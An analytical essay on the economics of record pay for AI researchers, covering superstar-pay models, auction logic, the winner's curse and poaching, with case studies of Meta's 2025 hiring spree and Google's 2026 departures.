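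The talent differences behind this pay are tiny. Gabaix and Landier calculated that if the 250th-largest company, worth $25 billion, could replace its chief executive with the country's best for a year at no extra salary, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million. But the median chief executive in the top 500 earned about $8.3 million, and the best earned 6.3 times as much, or about $52 million. The company would have to pay $44 million more to gain $4 million, so the hire isn't worthwhile. A much larger company gains much more from the same 0.016% and can afford the best executive.

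### What 1% is worth to a lab

For an AI lab, the compute budget is the equivalent of company size. Suppose a researcher's choices make the lab's compute 1% more productive than the next-best hire's would. If compute is worth what it costs, that advantage is worth $200 million a year to a lab that spends $20 billion a year on compute, and $2 million to one that spends $200 million.

She won't necessarily receive that much, because her employer only has to outbid the next lab. Suppose three labs spend $20 billion, $10 billion and $200 million a year on compute, and there are three researchers, each of whom makes it 1% more productive than the next best does. The weakest can earn $1 million elsewhere and joins the smallest lab. That lab would pay $2 million extra for the second-best researcher, so the middle lab has to offer her at least $3 million. The middle lab would pay $100 million extra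 for the best researcher, so the largest lab has to offer her at least $103 million.

| Researcher | Lab's yearly compute budget | Lowest pay that keeps her | Lowest pay if every budget doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $20 billion | $103 million | $205 million |
| Second-best | $10 billion | $3 million | $5 million |
| Third-best | $200 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The best researcher earns 103 times as much as the third-best, although she makes compute only about 2% more productive. If every budget doubles, her pay doubles too, even though nobody has become better at research.

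These figures are minimums. The largest lab gains $200 million by employing the best researcher instead of the second-best, so it would pay her up to $203 million if it had to. Terviö's model leaves no room to bargain above the minimum because everyone has a rival who is almost as good, but there may be plenty of room when there are only a few labs and a few famous researchers. The example also gives each lab only one researcher, but in reality the largest lab could hire all three.

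Employers use a simpler version of this argument. In a July 2025 interview quoted in Siegler's *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Zuckerberg said that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the "50 or 70" best researchers, and that their pay was still small compared with the overall investment. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025), in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, made the same point about Meta, which planned to spend $66 billion to $72 billion that year on data centers and other capital goods. A typical software start-up spends 70% to 80% of its money on salaries and has to watch them closely, while a company that trains large models can pay a small staff very well. Ng compares such a company to Netflix, which was spending $18 billion a year on films and shows and could easily pay its 14,000 employees above the market rate. In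 The Philadelphia Inquirer, the economist Avi Goldfarb thought paying $100 million could be reasonable for a company with Meta's 2024 profit of $62.4 billion.

These comparisons show that Meta can afford the pay, but not that it is worth paying. A company with $62.4 billion in profit could also absorb a $100 million loss on something useless. The offer makes sense only if the researcher improves what the compute produces by enough to justify the pay. About a decade earlier, while leading a team that was scaling up AI, Ng tried to work this out with spreadsheets that estimated the output of N employees with M chips, to find the best mix for his budget.

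A researcher on the $300 million package from the earlier example costs at most $75 million a year. To cover that cost at a lab with a $20 billion compute budget, she has to make the compute about 0.4% more productive than a substitute would. That is more than 20 times the 0.016% that separates the best chief executive from the 250th. But 0.016% of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion is about $150 million. A very small advantage could therefore justify the package if a researcher affects the whole company's value as a chief executive does, but very few researchers do.

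### Rising budgets and rising pay

If compute budgets set pay, pay should have grown with them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. If the formula for chief executives holds for AI researchers, that increase alone would raise top researchers' pay by about 70% in one year. The raise would be less than 10% if AI researchers are more like the entertainers in the television study.

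The best long-run data are consistent with either explanation. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their earnings. The top 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. In universities, which can't deploy a discovery to a billion users, the top 1% went from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left for industry eventually earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

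The best industry researchers are unlikely to have become three times as able in twenty years, so most of the rise in their pay probably came from changes in their employers. Academics who moved to industry mainly joined large, established firms, as the assignment model would predict. But the best academics may have been the most likely to leave, which would also widen the pay gap between industry and universities. The data end in 2021, before the largest offers.

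The formula also gives a reason for lower pay at Chinese labs. Gabaix and Landier expect an executive to earn less in a country where the other companies are smaller, even if her own company is the same size, because fewer competitors can bid for her. Chinese AI companies spend much less on compute, and some researchers can't or won't move abroad. But the size of other companies explained pay differences between countries less well than the formula predicts, and Gabaix and Landier call their international data only indicative.

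### The pay gap in forecasts of automated research

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically because AI systems are improving AI. Some arguments about it depend on how much better the best researchers are than average ones, because a company that can automate research could run many copies of an AI as good as its best researcher.

Epoch AI warns against using pay to measure differences in researchers' quality. If a hundredfold pay gap came from a hundredfold gap in quality, simulating a top researcher would speed up research far more than simulating an average one. If most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect, the advantage could be much smaller.

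In Greenblatt's formula, the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55. If the copies are 100 times as productive as average researchers, progress is 12.6 times as fast as with the same number of average copies, but if they are twice as productive, it is only 1.5 times as fast. The formula probably understates the value of good judgement when chips are scarce, but the difference between the two cases would remain large.

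Copying would also remove much of the reason for the pay gap. A lab pays so much for the best researcher because she can't work for its competitor at the same time. If every lab could run as many copies of her as it liked, her work would be worth as much as before, but labs wouldn't have to outbid each other for it.

Epoch AI doubts that many people who expect an intelligence explosion rely heavily on the pay gap. A small gap in pay-adjusted quality isn't established either, because the argument shows only that large pay differences are compatible with both small and large differences in ability. Gabaix and Landier add that their 0.016% measures talent as the market perceives it, from noisy signals such as past results, and that true differences are "surely greater".

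### Weak boards, luck and unproven people

A competing explanation for executive pay is that chief executives have too much influence over the boards that set it. Gabaix and Landier tested this with an index of how well companies protect their shareholders. A company two standard deviations worse on the index paid its chief executive 11.4% more, which is small compared with a sixfold rise in pay. But the index is noisy, so the true effect is probably larger.

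Luck may also affect pay. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001) that oil executives' pay rose with the oil price, which the executives did not control. Weak boards could explain this, but so could the assignment model, in which a higher oil price makes every oil company larger and good management worth more. The paper's finding that better-governed companies paid less for luck is harder to explain with the model.

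A more serious problem for the assignment model is that American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, even though companies grew. One explanation is that companies then mostly promoted their own staff, so they rarely bid for outsiders. The model has fit the data better since then. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report that the value of large companies fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 and executives' pay by 28%, and that both rose by about a fifth over the next two years. AI researchers change employers often, so their market is more like the recent market for executives than the earlier one.

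An executive whom nobody can overrule may offer researchers too much, and Siegler points out that Zuckerberg controls Meta as its founder. The usual story about weak boards doesn't fit as well, because a researcher who negotiates with Meta doesn't sit on its board. Overpaying can also spread. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, pay doubles at every company. If 10% decide to pay half as much, it falls by only 9%. One lab that overpays can therefore raise researchers' pay at labs that judge their value correctly.

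High pay doesn't always go to the most able people. In *Risk and the CEO Market*, Edmans and Gabaix (2010) explain why some large companies hire executives of low talent at high pay. A riskier job requires higher pay to attract anyone, so the company may settle for someone less able. A lab with an uncertain future may also have to pay this premium.

Autor also objects that talent is costly to discover and may not be rare. He illustrates this with a market for film actors, based on another paper by Terviö. A film costs $4 million to make, and nobody knows how good an actor is until the film comes out, when everybody finds out. Talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a film's revenue is proportional to it. Studios that try out unknown actors break even on average, so an average actor, with a talent of 50, brings in $4 million and one with a talent of 100 brings in $8 million. The best actor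 can then earn the $4 million difference.

Now suppose unknown actors could pay $1.5 million for a first role. Studios would try out many more of them and raise the cutoff for keeping an actor from 50 to 80. The average quality of the actors on screen would rise from 72 to 80, and the best actor's pay would fall from $4 million to $1 million a film. The potential talent is the same in both cases, but more people get a chance to prove it in the second.

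Large training runs cost far more than $4 million, and no young researcher can buy the right to lead one, so labs compete for the few people who have already done it. Some of the money that looks like a reward for rare ability may be payment for a track record, and the superstar effect would magnify that payment too.

All of these explanations are hard to test because nobody can observe the 1% directly. Economists who study chief executives at least have decades of published pay and share prices for hundreds of companies, but AI has only a few large employers, and most pay is secret. The offers that employers refuse to make do provide some evidence. If a lab with $20 billion of compute turns down a candidate who would cost $100 million a year more than its current choice, it presumably doesn't expect her to make that compute 0.5% more productive. But this only puts an upper limit on the lab's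 own estimate, which the lab can't check because it has no second copy of its training program for comparison.

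## What a record offer reveals about the firm that makes it

People often argue that individual researchers must drive AI progress because the companies that know most about AI pay some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. This argument rests on three premises. First, a firm's bid must match what the researcher is worth to it. Second, her worth must come from better models, since a lab might also pay for an advantage over competitors that doesn't advance the field. Third, the value must lie in her own ability, since a lab might be paying for what she learned at her last job or for the impression her arrival makes. If any of these premises is false, the conclusion can be wrong even if the offer is genuine.

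### What a winning bid shows

Hiring a famous researcher works roughly like an auction, because the winner only has to outbid the next lab. If she is worth $400 million to one lab and $250 million to the next, and cares only about money, the price ends up somewhere between the two. In general,

second-highest valuation ≤ winning bid ≤ winner's own valuation

An outsider who learns that a researcher accepted $300 million can conclude that the firm that hired her thought she was worth at least that much and that no other firm thought she was worth more. The hiring firm's valuation could be $301 million or $3 billion.

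Even these limits are loose. Suppose a researcher's current lab is the next-highest bidder and values her at $250 million. If she likes her colleagues and wants an extra $80 million to leave them, the winner has to pay about $330 million. The losing lab may also stop bidding early to protect its pay scale. If a $300 million raise for one researcher means raises of $5 million each for 40 of her colleagues, keeping her costs $500 million. Apple's refusal to match Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang therefore doesn't prove that Apple thought he was worth less than $200 million.

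Several high bids for one person are also weaker evidence than they look, because the bidders watch each other. 华尔街见闻 reports that new recruits in China use one company's offer to negotiate with the next. Where two companies compete fiercely, a recruit can sometimes get a raise without an interview, in which case the second company relies entirely on the first one's judgement.

Finally, a record offer is by definition the largest of many. It comes from the firm most eager to hire, at the time it is most eager, so it is weak evidence of what researchers are worth to labs in general.

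### The break-even sum

Take the winner's valuation at face value for now. A lab that hopes to win some large prize breaks even on a hire when

increase in the chance of winning × value of the prize = cost of the hire

If the prize is worth $1 trillion, a hire who costs $300 million has to raise the lab's chance of winning it by 0.03 percentage points to be worth the money, for example from 10% to 10.03%.

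A trillion dollars is not an absurd figure. Epoch AI describes the labs as racing to automate much of human labour, which might be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Anthropic alone was preparing for a stock market listing at a value of up to $2 trillion, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The later the prize arrives, the less it is worth today. If the trillion arrives in ten years and the lab discounts future money at 15% a year, it is worth about $247 billion now, and she has to add 0.12 points.

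The offer fixes only the product of the chance and the prize. Many combinations give the same $300 million:

| Value of the prize | Extra chance that justifies $300 million |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.3 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.03 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.003 points |

If the prize is an ordinary $10 billion, the offer suggests that the researcher is extraordinary, but if it is $10 trillion, the offer can make sense even if she hardly matters. People who treat the pay as proof of her importance have usually assumed a modest prize without noticing.

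No lab can have measured an effect of 0.03 percentage points. Detecting the difference between a 10% and a 10.03% chance of winning, at the usual statistical standards, would take about 16 million runs of the race with her and 16 million without her. Executives who make such offers are acting on a belief about the size of the prize and a guess about how much the person would improve their chances.

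The belief is easier to judge for a whole team. Fifty hires at $300 million each cost $15 billion, so they must add 1.5 percentage points on a $1 trillion prize to cover their cost. An executive could reasonably believe that a new team would achieve that, but its members may not contribute equally. The first five might account for most of the gain, or there might be no gain until the team is complete.

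### Weakening a competitor

When a researcher changes employers, her new employer may benefit from both her work and her old lab's loss. Suppose her work adds 0.01 percentage points to the new employer's chance of winning the $1 trillion prize. Her departure lowers her old lab's chance by 0.04 points, and half of that lost chance goes to her new employer and half to other labs. The new employer gains 0.03 points in total, so the $300 million is worth paying, but two-thirds of it pays for damage to a competitor.

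宁明亮Seerning thinks this defensive reasoning sets prices in the whole market, as each buyer asks how much it would lose if a rival got the person. The premium then depends on which skill is scarcest, so a researcher's price could fall when the shortage moves elsewhere, even if her ability hasn't changed.

The clearest evidence comes from an employee of a large Chinese company who spoke to 华尔街见闻. His company had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and was approaching each of them. It encouraged those who wouldn't come to found their own companies and offered to help them find investors. Since these founders wouldn't be working for the company, weakening the competitor must have been much of its aim. But this is one anonymous account, and the company may also have hoped to profit from the start-ups.

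A competitor can protect itself against poaching by keeping a spare team. One ByteDance employee said that in core areas the company always keeps two teams of similar ability, so that if a rival hires one away, the other can take over. Poaching from such a company achieves little. But a spare team is expensive, and a company would hardly pay for one if it could replace people quickly from outside.

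Hiring a researcher to keep her from a rival is worth money only if she matters to that rival. An offer made for this reason is therefore some evidence that individual researchers matter to firms. It is poor evidence that they matter to the field, because the firm would make the same offer even if her move left overall progress unchanged.

### Buying the results of other people's experiments

Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. 华尔街见闻 reports that one complete experiment on a large model can cost more than 100 million yuan, or about $15 million, in compute. If a researcher remembers how 20 of these turned out, her new employer could avoid spending about $300 million to repeat them. Knowing which experiments failed is especially valuable, since companies rarely publish failures.

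To the extent that a lab is paying for what a researcher learned from her former employer's experiments, its offer reflects the compute that employer spent. This fits the view that progress follows compute. A competent researcher with no special talent would be worth a lot in the months after leaving a lab that had just finished a hundred large experiments.

But know-how alone doesn't easily explain a record offer. If ten members of a team saw the same results, a competitor can approach all ten and hire the one who asks for least. Only someone who knows something the other nine don't, such as how the parts of the recipe fit together, can charge far more. People in the Chinese industry also say that candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, so a company can learn a good deal from people it never hires.

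Know-how also goes out of date, so a lab that buys it should want to pay early and over a short period. The large first-year payments in Meta's reported offers fit this. But anyone leaving a good job wants money up front, which would explain the payments equally well.

Some hires do seem to have brought a recipe with them. In the second half of 2024, Zhou Chang, who had led the pretraining of models on text, images and video at Alibaba, joined ByteDance for a package of more than 10 million yuan a year. 华尔街见闻 credits him with quick advances there that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's popular video model. But ByteDance also had a great deal of compute and video data, and the report gives no way to separate the effect of his knowledge from that of his ability. The case is therefore better evidence of why a firm would make such an offer than of how much the hire was worth.

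### Attracting recruits and investors

A famous hire can make a lab more attractive to other researchers. If five good researchers join because she did, and the lab would otherwise have had to pay each of them $20 million more, she has saved it $100 million before doing any research. Tencent hired well-known researchers from Silicon Valley and let them lead teams. Headhunters now cite these cases when they tell candidates that they would be one of several hundred top researchers at OpenAI but could be in charge at a large Chinese company.

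In his own account, Mark Zuckerberg puts more weight on chips. Newser's *Zuckerberg* reports him saying that the researchers he talks to want few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible. He called having the most compute per researcher a strategic advantage, partly because it attracts people. Palazzolo's *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals* reports that companies such as OpenAI are sometimes short of chips for developing new models, and that Zuckerberg implied Meta could offer each researcher more.

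That makes cash a poor measure of what a lab offers. Exclusive use of 5,000 chips for a year would cost about $88 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, which is more than one year's pay under the $300 million package. A researcher who accepts less money to join a lab with more chips may be taking the more valuable offer.

The audience for a record offer may also include shareholders. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Meta's finance chief told investors to expect another sharp rise in capital spending, and Zuckerberg described the "elite, talent-dense team" he was building. Investors who are about to pay for data centres want to know that somebody can use them. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the hire pays for itself if it makes the share price 0.02% higher than it would otherwise be. Shares move by more than that in minutes for no clear reason, so nobody can show that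 the hire raised the price, or that Meta made it partly for that purpose. Even if Meta did, that would imply only that investors believe in star researchers. If labs hire stars because investors believe in them, and investors believe in them because labs hire them, prices could stay high for a while without anyone having checked what the stars contribute.

### Catching up and using the chips

Meta made its offers after Llama 4 had disappointed. Evans (2025), an independent technology analyst, said the purpose was to get Meta "back to the forefront" of generative AI. ByteDance was similarly eager for a breakthrough in large models in 2024, and the head of its model team had made his career in search, recommendation and advertising. Its founder spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind, to take over.

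A company in this position has money and chips but lacks people who have already built a leading model. Such people therefore add more there than at the lab they come from, which has many of them. This would explain why a lab with a weak model makes the record offers. The explanation holds even if the people it hires are no better than the colleagues they leave, because having built a leading model once may be enough.

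The chips a firm already owns add to the pressure to make large offers. Meta planned to spend about $70 billion on capital goods in 2025. If equipment at that price loses its value over five years, the loss is $14 billion a year, or $38 million a day, whether or not anyone uses it well. If poor decisions waste a tenth of it, a research lead who ends the waste saves enough to cover a $300 million package in about eleven weeks. 宁明亮Seerning similarly argues that a high salary works partly as insurance, since a training run that collapses because of a bad setting and has to start again can cost tens of millions of yuan or more.

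This motive implies large budgets and an expensive shortage of experience. It is weaker evidence of exceptional talent, because the next-best lead might also have ended most of the waste. The money already spent doesn't by itself justify a high offer. A company that can't use its chips well could rent them to somebody who can, so the most it should pay for better staff is the value of what they would achieve with the chips minus the rent.

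### What the companies say

In a July 2025 interview, Zuckerberg gave the size of Meta's compute budget as his main reason for chasing the "50 or 70" best researchers. In a passage Siegler quotes, he also said that all the labs wanted the same small group. But he didn't say how much better these researchers were than the next 50, and the argument that record pay shows individuals drive progress depends on that difference. He was also recruiting at the time, so he had good reason to flatter the people he wanted to hire.

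Benjamin Mann of Anthropic gave a more specific argument the same month in a podcast interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*. He said that making inference, which means running finished models for customers, 1% or 5% more efficient is worth an enormous amount to a company with Anthropic's sales. He thought $100 million over four years was "pretty cheap" by comparison.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of Mann's calculation. The company spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, or about $4.7 billion a year. If three-quarters of that served customers, a 1% saving on that share was worth $35 million a year and a 5% saving $175 million, compared with $25 million a year for the package. At the spending rate of late 2026, a 1% saving would be worth almost $300 million a year. So the calculation works if nobody else at Anthropic would have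 found the saving. If a colleague would have found it six months later, the 1% saving was worth about $17 million in 2025, less than one year of the researcher's pay.

Anthropic can also gain hundreds of millions of dollars from cheaper inference without any advance in what the best models can do. And although Mann called the price cheap, Anthropic didn't pay it. One of its co-founders publicly refused to match Meta's offers. Perhaps Anthropic could keep most of its people for less, which the auction model allows, since a lab that researchers prefer can win with a lower bid.

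Anthropic states in its S-1 that it depends on its staff, calling talent "one of our most important advantages" in a passage Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. It told investors that it had to keep exceptional people and recruit researchers and engineers who share its mission, and that changes in immigration policy could make this harder. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports a separate warning that the government might target staff visas because of the company's positions on AI policy. Anthropic also lists its chief executive's reputation as a risk.

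These statements are weak evidence about individual researchers. A company lists risks so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody warned them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. In the passages the press has quoted, Anthropic names no indispensable researcher and says it needs a density of talent, which is a property of a group. One shortage it admits to is in building data centres, where it has little experience of managing large projects and will need to hire people with more.

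The filing also reports that revenue per employee rose by about 371% in a year, to almost five times its earlier level. This average rose because demand, compute and the models all grew; Anthropic's staff can't have become five times as able. It does help to explain the pay, because when revenue per employee is this high, even a small difference between two candidates is worth a lot of money.

Anthropic expects to depend less on people for research, however. It told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. If the plan succeeds, human researchers will be most valuable in the years just before it does. A lab that believes this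 should pay them a great deal now and be reluctant to promise much for later.

### How firms pay too much

The calculations so far assume that labs estimate a researcher's value correctly. Even if their estimates are right on average, the winner will tend to overpay, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, explained it in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). Oil companies had earned poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Their estimates of how much oil lay under each tract varied widely, and the winning company had usually guessed too high.

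Suppose a researcher is worth $200 million to any lab that hires her, and that each lab's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $100 million. The table shows what the winner pays on average if no lab corrects for the curse. In sealed bidding, each lab offers what it thinks she is worth without knowing the other offers. In open bidding, the price rises until the lab with the second-highest estimate drops out.

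| Number of labs bidding | Average price, sealed bids | Average price, open bidding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $256 million | $144 million |
| 3 | $285 million | $200 million |
| 5 | $316 million | $250 million |
| 10 | $354 million | $300 million |

Only a handful of companies can bid hundreds of millions, so the winner's curse should be mild if candidates shop around openly. Some employers try to prevent them from doing so. 华尔街见闻 describes AI companies that pay a signing bonus of three months' salary to recruits who start within a week, two months' salary to those who start within two weeks, and nothing after three weeks. When candidates have less time to compare offers, the bidding becomes more like a sealed-bid auction, in which the winner overpays more.

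The current employer has watched the researcher work for years and knows her value best. If it lets her leave, the new employer should wonder why. If OpenAI raises the pay of the people it knows to be its best, a competitor will hire mainly the others. Sometimes the reason is harmless, such as the old employer being short of cash or needing her skills less. But an outside bidder who ignores the possibility that the old employer thinks she is worth less than the offer will pay too much on average.

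A lab also tends to overestimate the stars it picks from a long list. If candidates' true values have a standard deviation of $50 million and the lab's estimates are off by the same $100 million as before, on average only a fifth of any difference the lab sees is real. A candidate who looks $300 million better than average is then, on average, $60 million better. Professional sport suggests that experience doesn't fix this. *The Loser's Curse* (2013), by Cade Massey and Richard Thaler, studied how American football teams choose young players. It found that a player was better than the next one chosen at his position only slightly more than half the time, although teams gave up a great deal to choose earlier. Teams have years of game film and statistics for every candidate, more than a lab has for a rival's researcher.

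Labs can correct for the winner's curse by bidding below their estimates, and by more when there are many bidders, but we don't know whether they do. Epoch AI concedes that labs may misjudge how much researcher quality matters. Bidding is least disciplined where nobody can overrule the chief executive, as at Meta. Evans lists some of Zuckerberg's earlier gambles, including buying Instagram and WhatsApp for prices that seemed crazy and spending more than $100 billion on virtual and augmented reality. Instagram turned out to be a bargain, while the headsets have lost a great deal of money so far. Zuckerberg was equally willing to spend on both, so his willingness to spend on researchers is a poor guide to whether that bet will pay off.

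### When a gain for one lab is no gain for the world

A firm can correctly value a hire and still bid more than the hire is worth to everybody else. If several labs compete for one prize, their chances of winning add up to at most 100%. A researcher whose move shifts a 0.03% chance of winning a $1 trillion prize from one lab to another is worth $300 million to her new employer, and the other labs lose the same amount. If two labs each pay $300 million to hire a star from the other, both may end up with the chances they started with, having spent $600 million between them.

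Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster than others, with almost no benefit to society. Trading firms use up real resources on cables and towers, whereas a lab's money goes to the researcher, who can spend it on something useful. The waste in AI comes mostly from the work people stop doing, for example when a good teacher leaves a university to strengthen one of five similar labs.

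But private value doesn't always exceed social value. If automation is worth $20 trillion a year to the world, a researcher who brings it eight minutes closer has created $300 million of value, most of which her employer will never collect. That value depends on whether she speeds up the field at all. A researcher who only changes employers speeds it up if she gets more done in the new place, perhaps because it has more chips, and slows it down if she leaves behind a team that worked well. An earlier arrival could also do harm. Anthropic itself warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a faster race leaves less time to deal with them. The offer doesn't measure any of this, since the lab has no reason to count effects on others.

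### What follows from the offer

The most reliable conclusion from a record offer is that the firm expects an enormous prize. If one researcher can't plausibly add more than one percentage point to a lab's chance of success, a $300 million offer implies a prize of at least $30 billion. If the most anyone could add is a tenth of a point, it implies at least $300 billion. Even if the firm's motive is unrelated to the researcher's ability, such as weakening a competitor or reassuring investors, paying that much makes no sense unless the market is very valuable.

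The offer also suggests that the firm has a large compute budget. For the $300 million package to be worthwhile, a lab that spends $200 million a year on compute would need the researcher to make that compute 37% more productive, so it won't bid. The companies that can bid are making much larger commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's future leases for compute and infrastructure alone come to $417 billion.

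A record offer also shows that the firm is in a hurry. Given a few years, it could train its own researchers, as companies in other industries do, and repeat the experiments its rivals have already run. Expiring signing bonuses, early vesting and a chief executive who recruits personally make sense only if a delay of months is very expensive.

The offer shows that a rich firm thinks the researcher would add something. We can't tell how much without also knowing the size of the prize, which the offer doesn't show.

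If this reading is right, pay should rise and fall with the hiring firms' finances, even if researchers' ability doesn't change. 宁明亮Seerning expects this. Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash its business generates, and technology companies are issuing about 70% more debt than a year earlier. If lenders pull back and budgets shrink, the record offers should disappear within a year or two. If firms kept making them through a long fall in compute spending, that would be much better evidence for the importance of individuals than the offers are now.

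## What happened after stars were hired or left

If a few people determine what a lab gets out of its compute, Meta should have improved after its hiring spree in 2025, and Google should have declined after it lost several famous researchers in 2026. Meta did improve. Google did fall behind, but its trouble began before the researchers left. Neither case isolates the effect of hiring or losing researchers, because both companies changed much else at the same time.

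### Meta after the hiring spree

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics widely dismissed it as a dud, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta then hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from competitors, ten of them from OpenAI, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Their new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on it, far behind the leading models. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

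Some of that jump would probably have come without famous hires. Muse Spark is a reasoning model, whereas Llama 4 answered immediately, and DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models in January 2025. A competent team with Meta's chips could have got much of the gain by following that method.

Meta then released new versions quickly. The table draws on Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) and, for October, a less authoritative source, Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

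| Month in 2026 | Model | Score at release | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Fourth |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 7 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Third, behind two Claude models |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder. The April model scored 52 at first and 43 on the version in use in August. Artificial Analysis's *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now lists an estimated score of 31 for it. On the August scale, Meta gained 11 points in four months.

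The September and October results also come from models that few people could use. Muse Spark 1.3 was in a limited preview for Meta's partners when it took third place, and Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Meta's coding product. Muse Wonder, the version that developers can buy, scored 44 in November, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A smaller model, Muse Ember, matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task. The lower cost could mean that Meta trains and runs models efficiently, or that it is willing to charge less.

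Meta's compute grew over the same period, but probably not fast enough to explain its change in rank. Its planned capital spending rose by about 80% from 2025 to 2026, compared with about 70% for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together, and Josh You estimates that compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing much faster. Capital spending is only a rough guide to research compute, but Meta doesn't seem to have overtaken anyone by buying chips faster. It already had a huge number of chips when Llama 4 failed, so it more likely improved by learning to use them better.

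This is good evidence that staff and organisation matter, but it doesn't show that the highest-paid people made the difference. Meta also created a new lab under a new head, stopped publishing the weights of its best models and, as *Life After Llama* reports, redesigned the model's architecture. Any of these changes could have helped, and the redesign may have been the recruits' work. Other labs reached a similar level by different routes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57 in August, three points more than Muse Spark 1.2, although Chinese labs generally spend much less on chips and pay.

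Several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. Andrew Tulloch, the best-known target of the hiring spree, told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving after about eleven months. He had spent eleven years at Meta before he went to OpenAI in 2023, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Albergotti writes that Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant, which it did the day before his announcement.

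If Meta's models slip in 2027 while its spending keeps rising, that will be better evidence that the researchers who left mattered than the improvement was that the ones who arrived did. The models Meta released in the autumn can't be used to test this, because Tulloch was there for part of their development.

### Google before and after the departures

On 17 June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. On 5 August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini together until that summer, according to Cai's Reuters report *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, so Google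 lost all three Gemini leads in seven weeks.

In May, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship of its next generation of models, and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says Google later quietly cancelled the model in favour of Gemini 4.

People inside Google mostly attributed the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro to causes other than the departures. Three engineers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, blamed a failure to prioritize coding (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, almost a year before Shazeer left, when Google was busy protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro*, citing Bloomberg,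 adds that several divisions were running overlapping coding projects and that many layers of managers had a say.

The delay may have caused some of the departures. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving out of frustration at being behind, for higher pay, and for shares in labs that had not yet gone public. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that half a dozen current and former employees described a loop in which low morale delayed models and the delays lowered morale. Google disputes this, saying that it lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and that more than 90% of the people it offers AI jobs accept.

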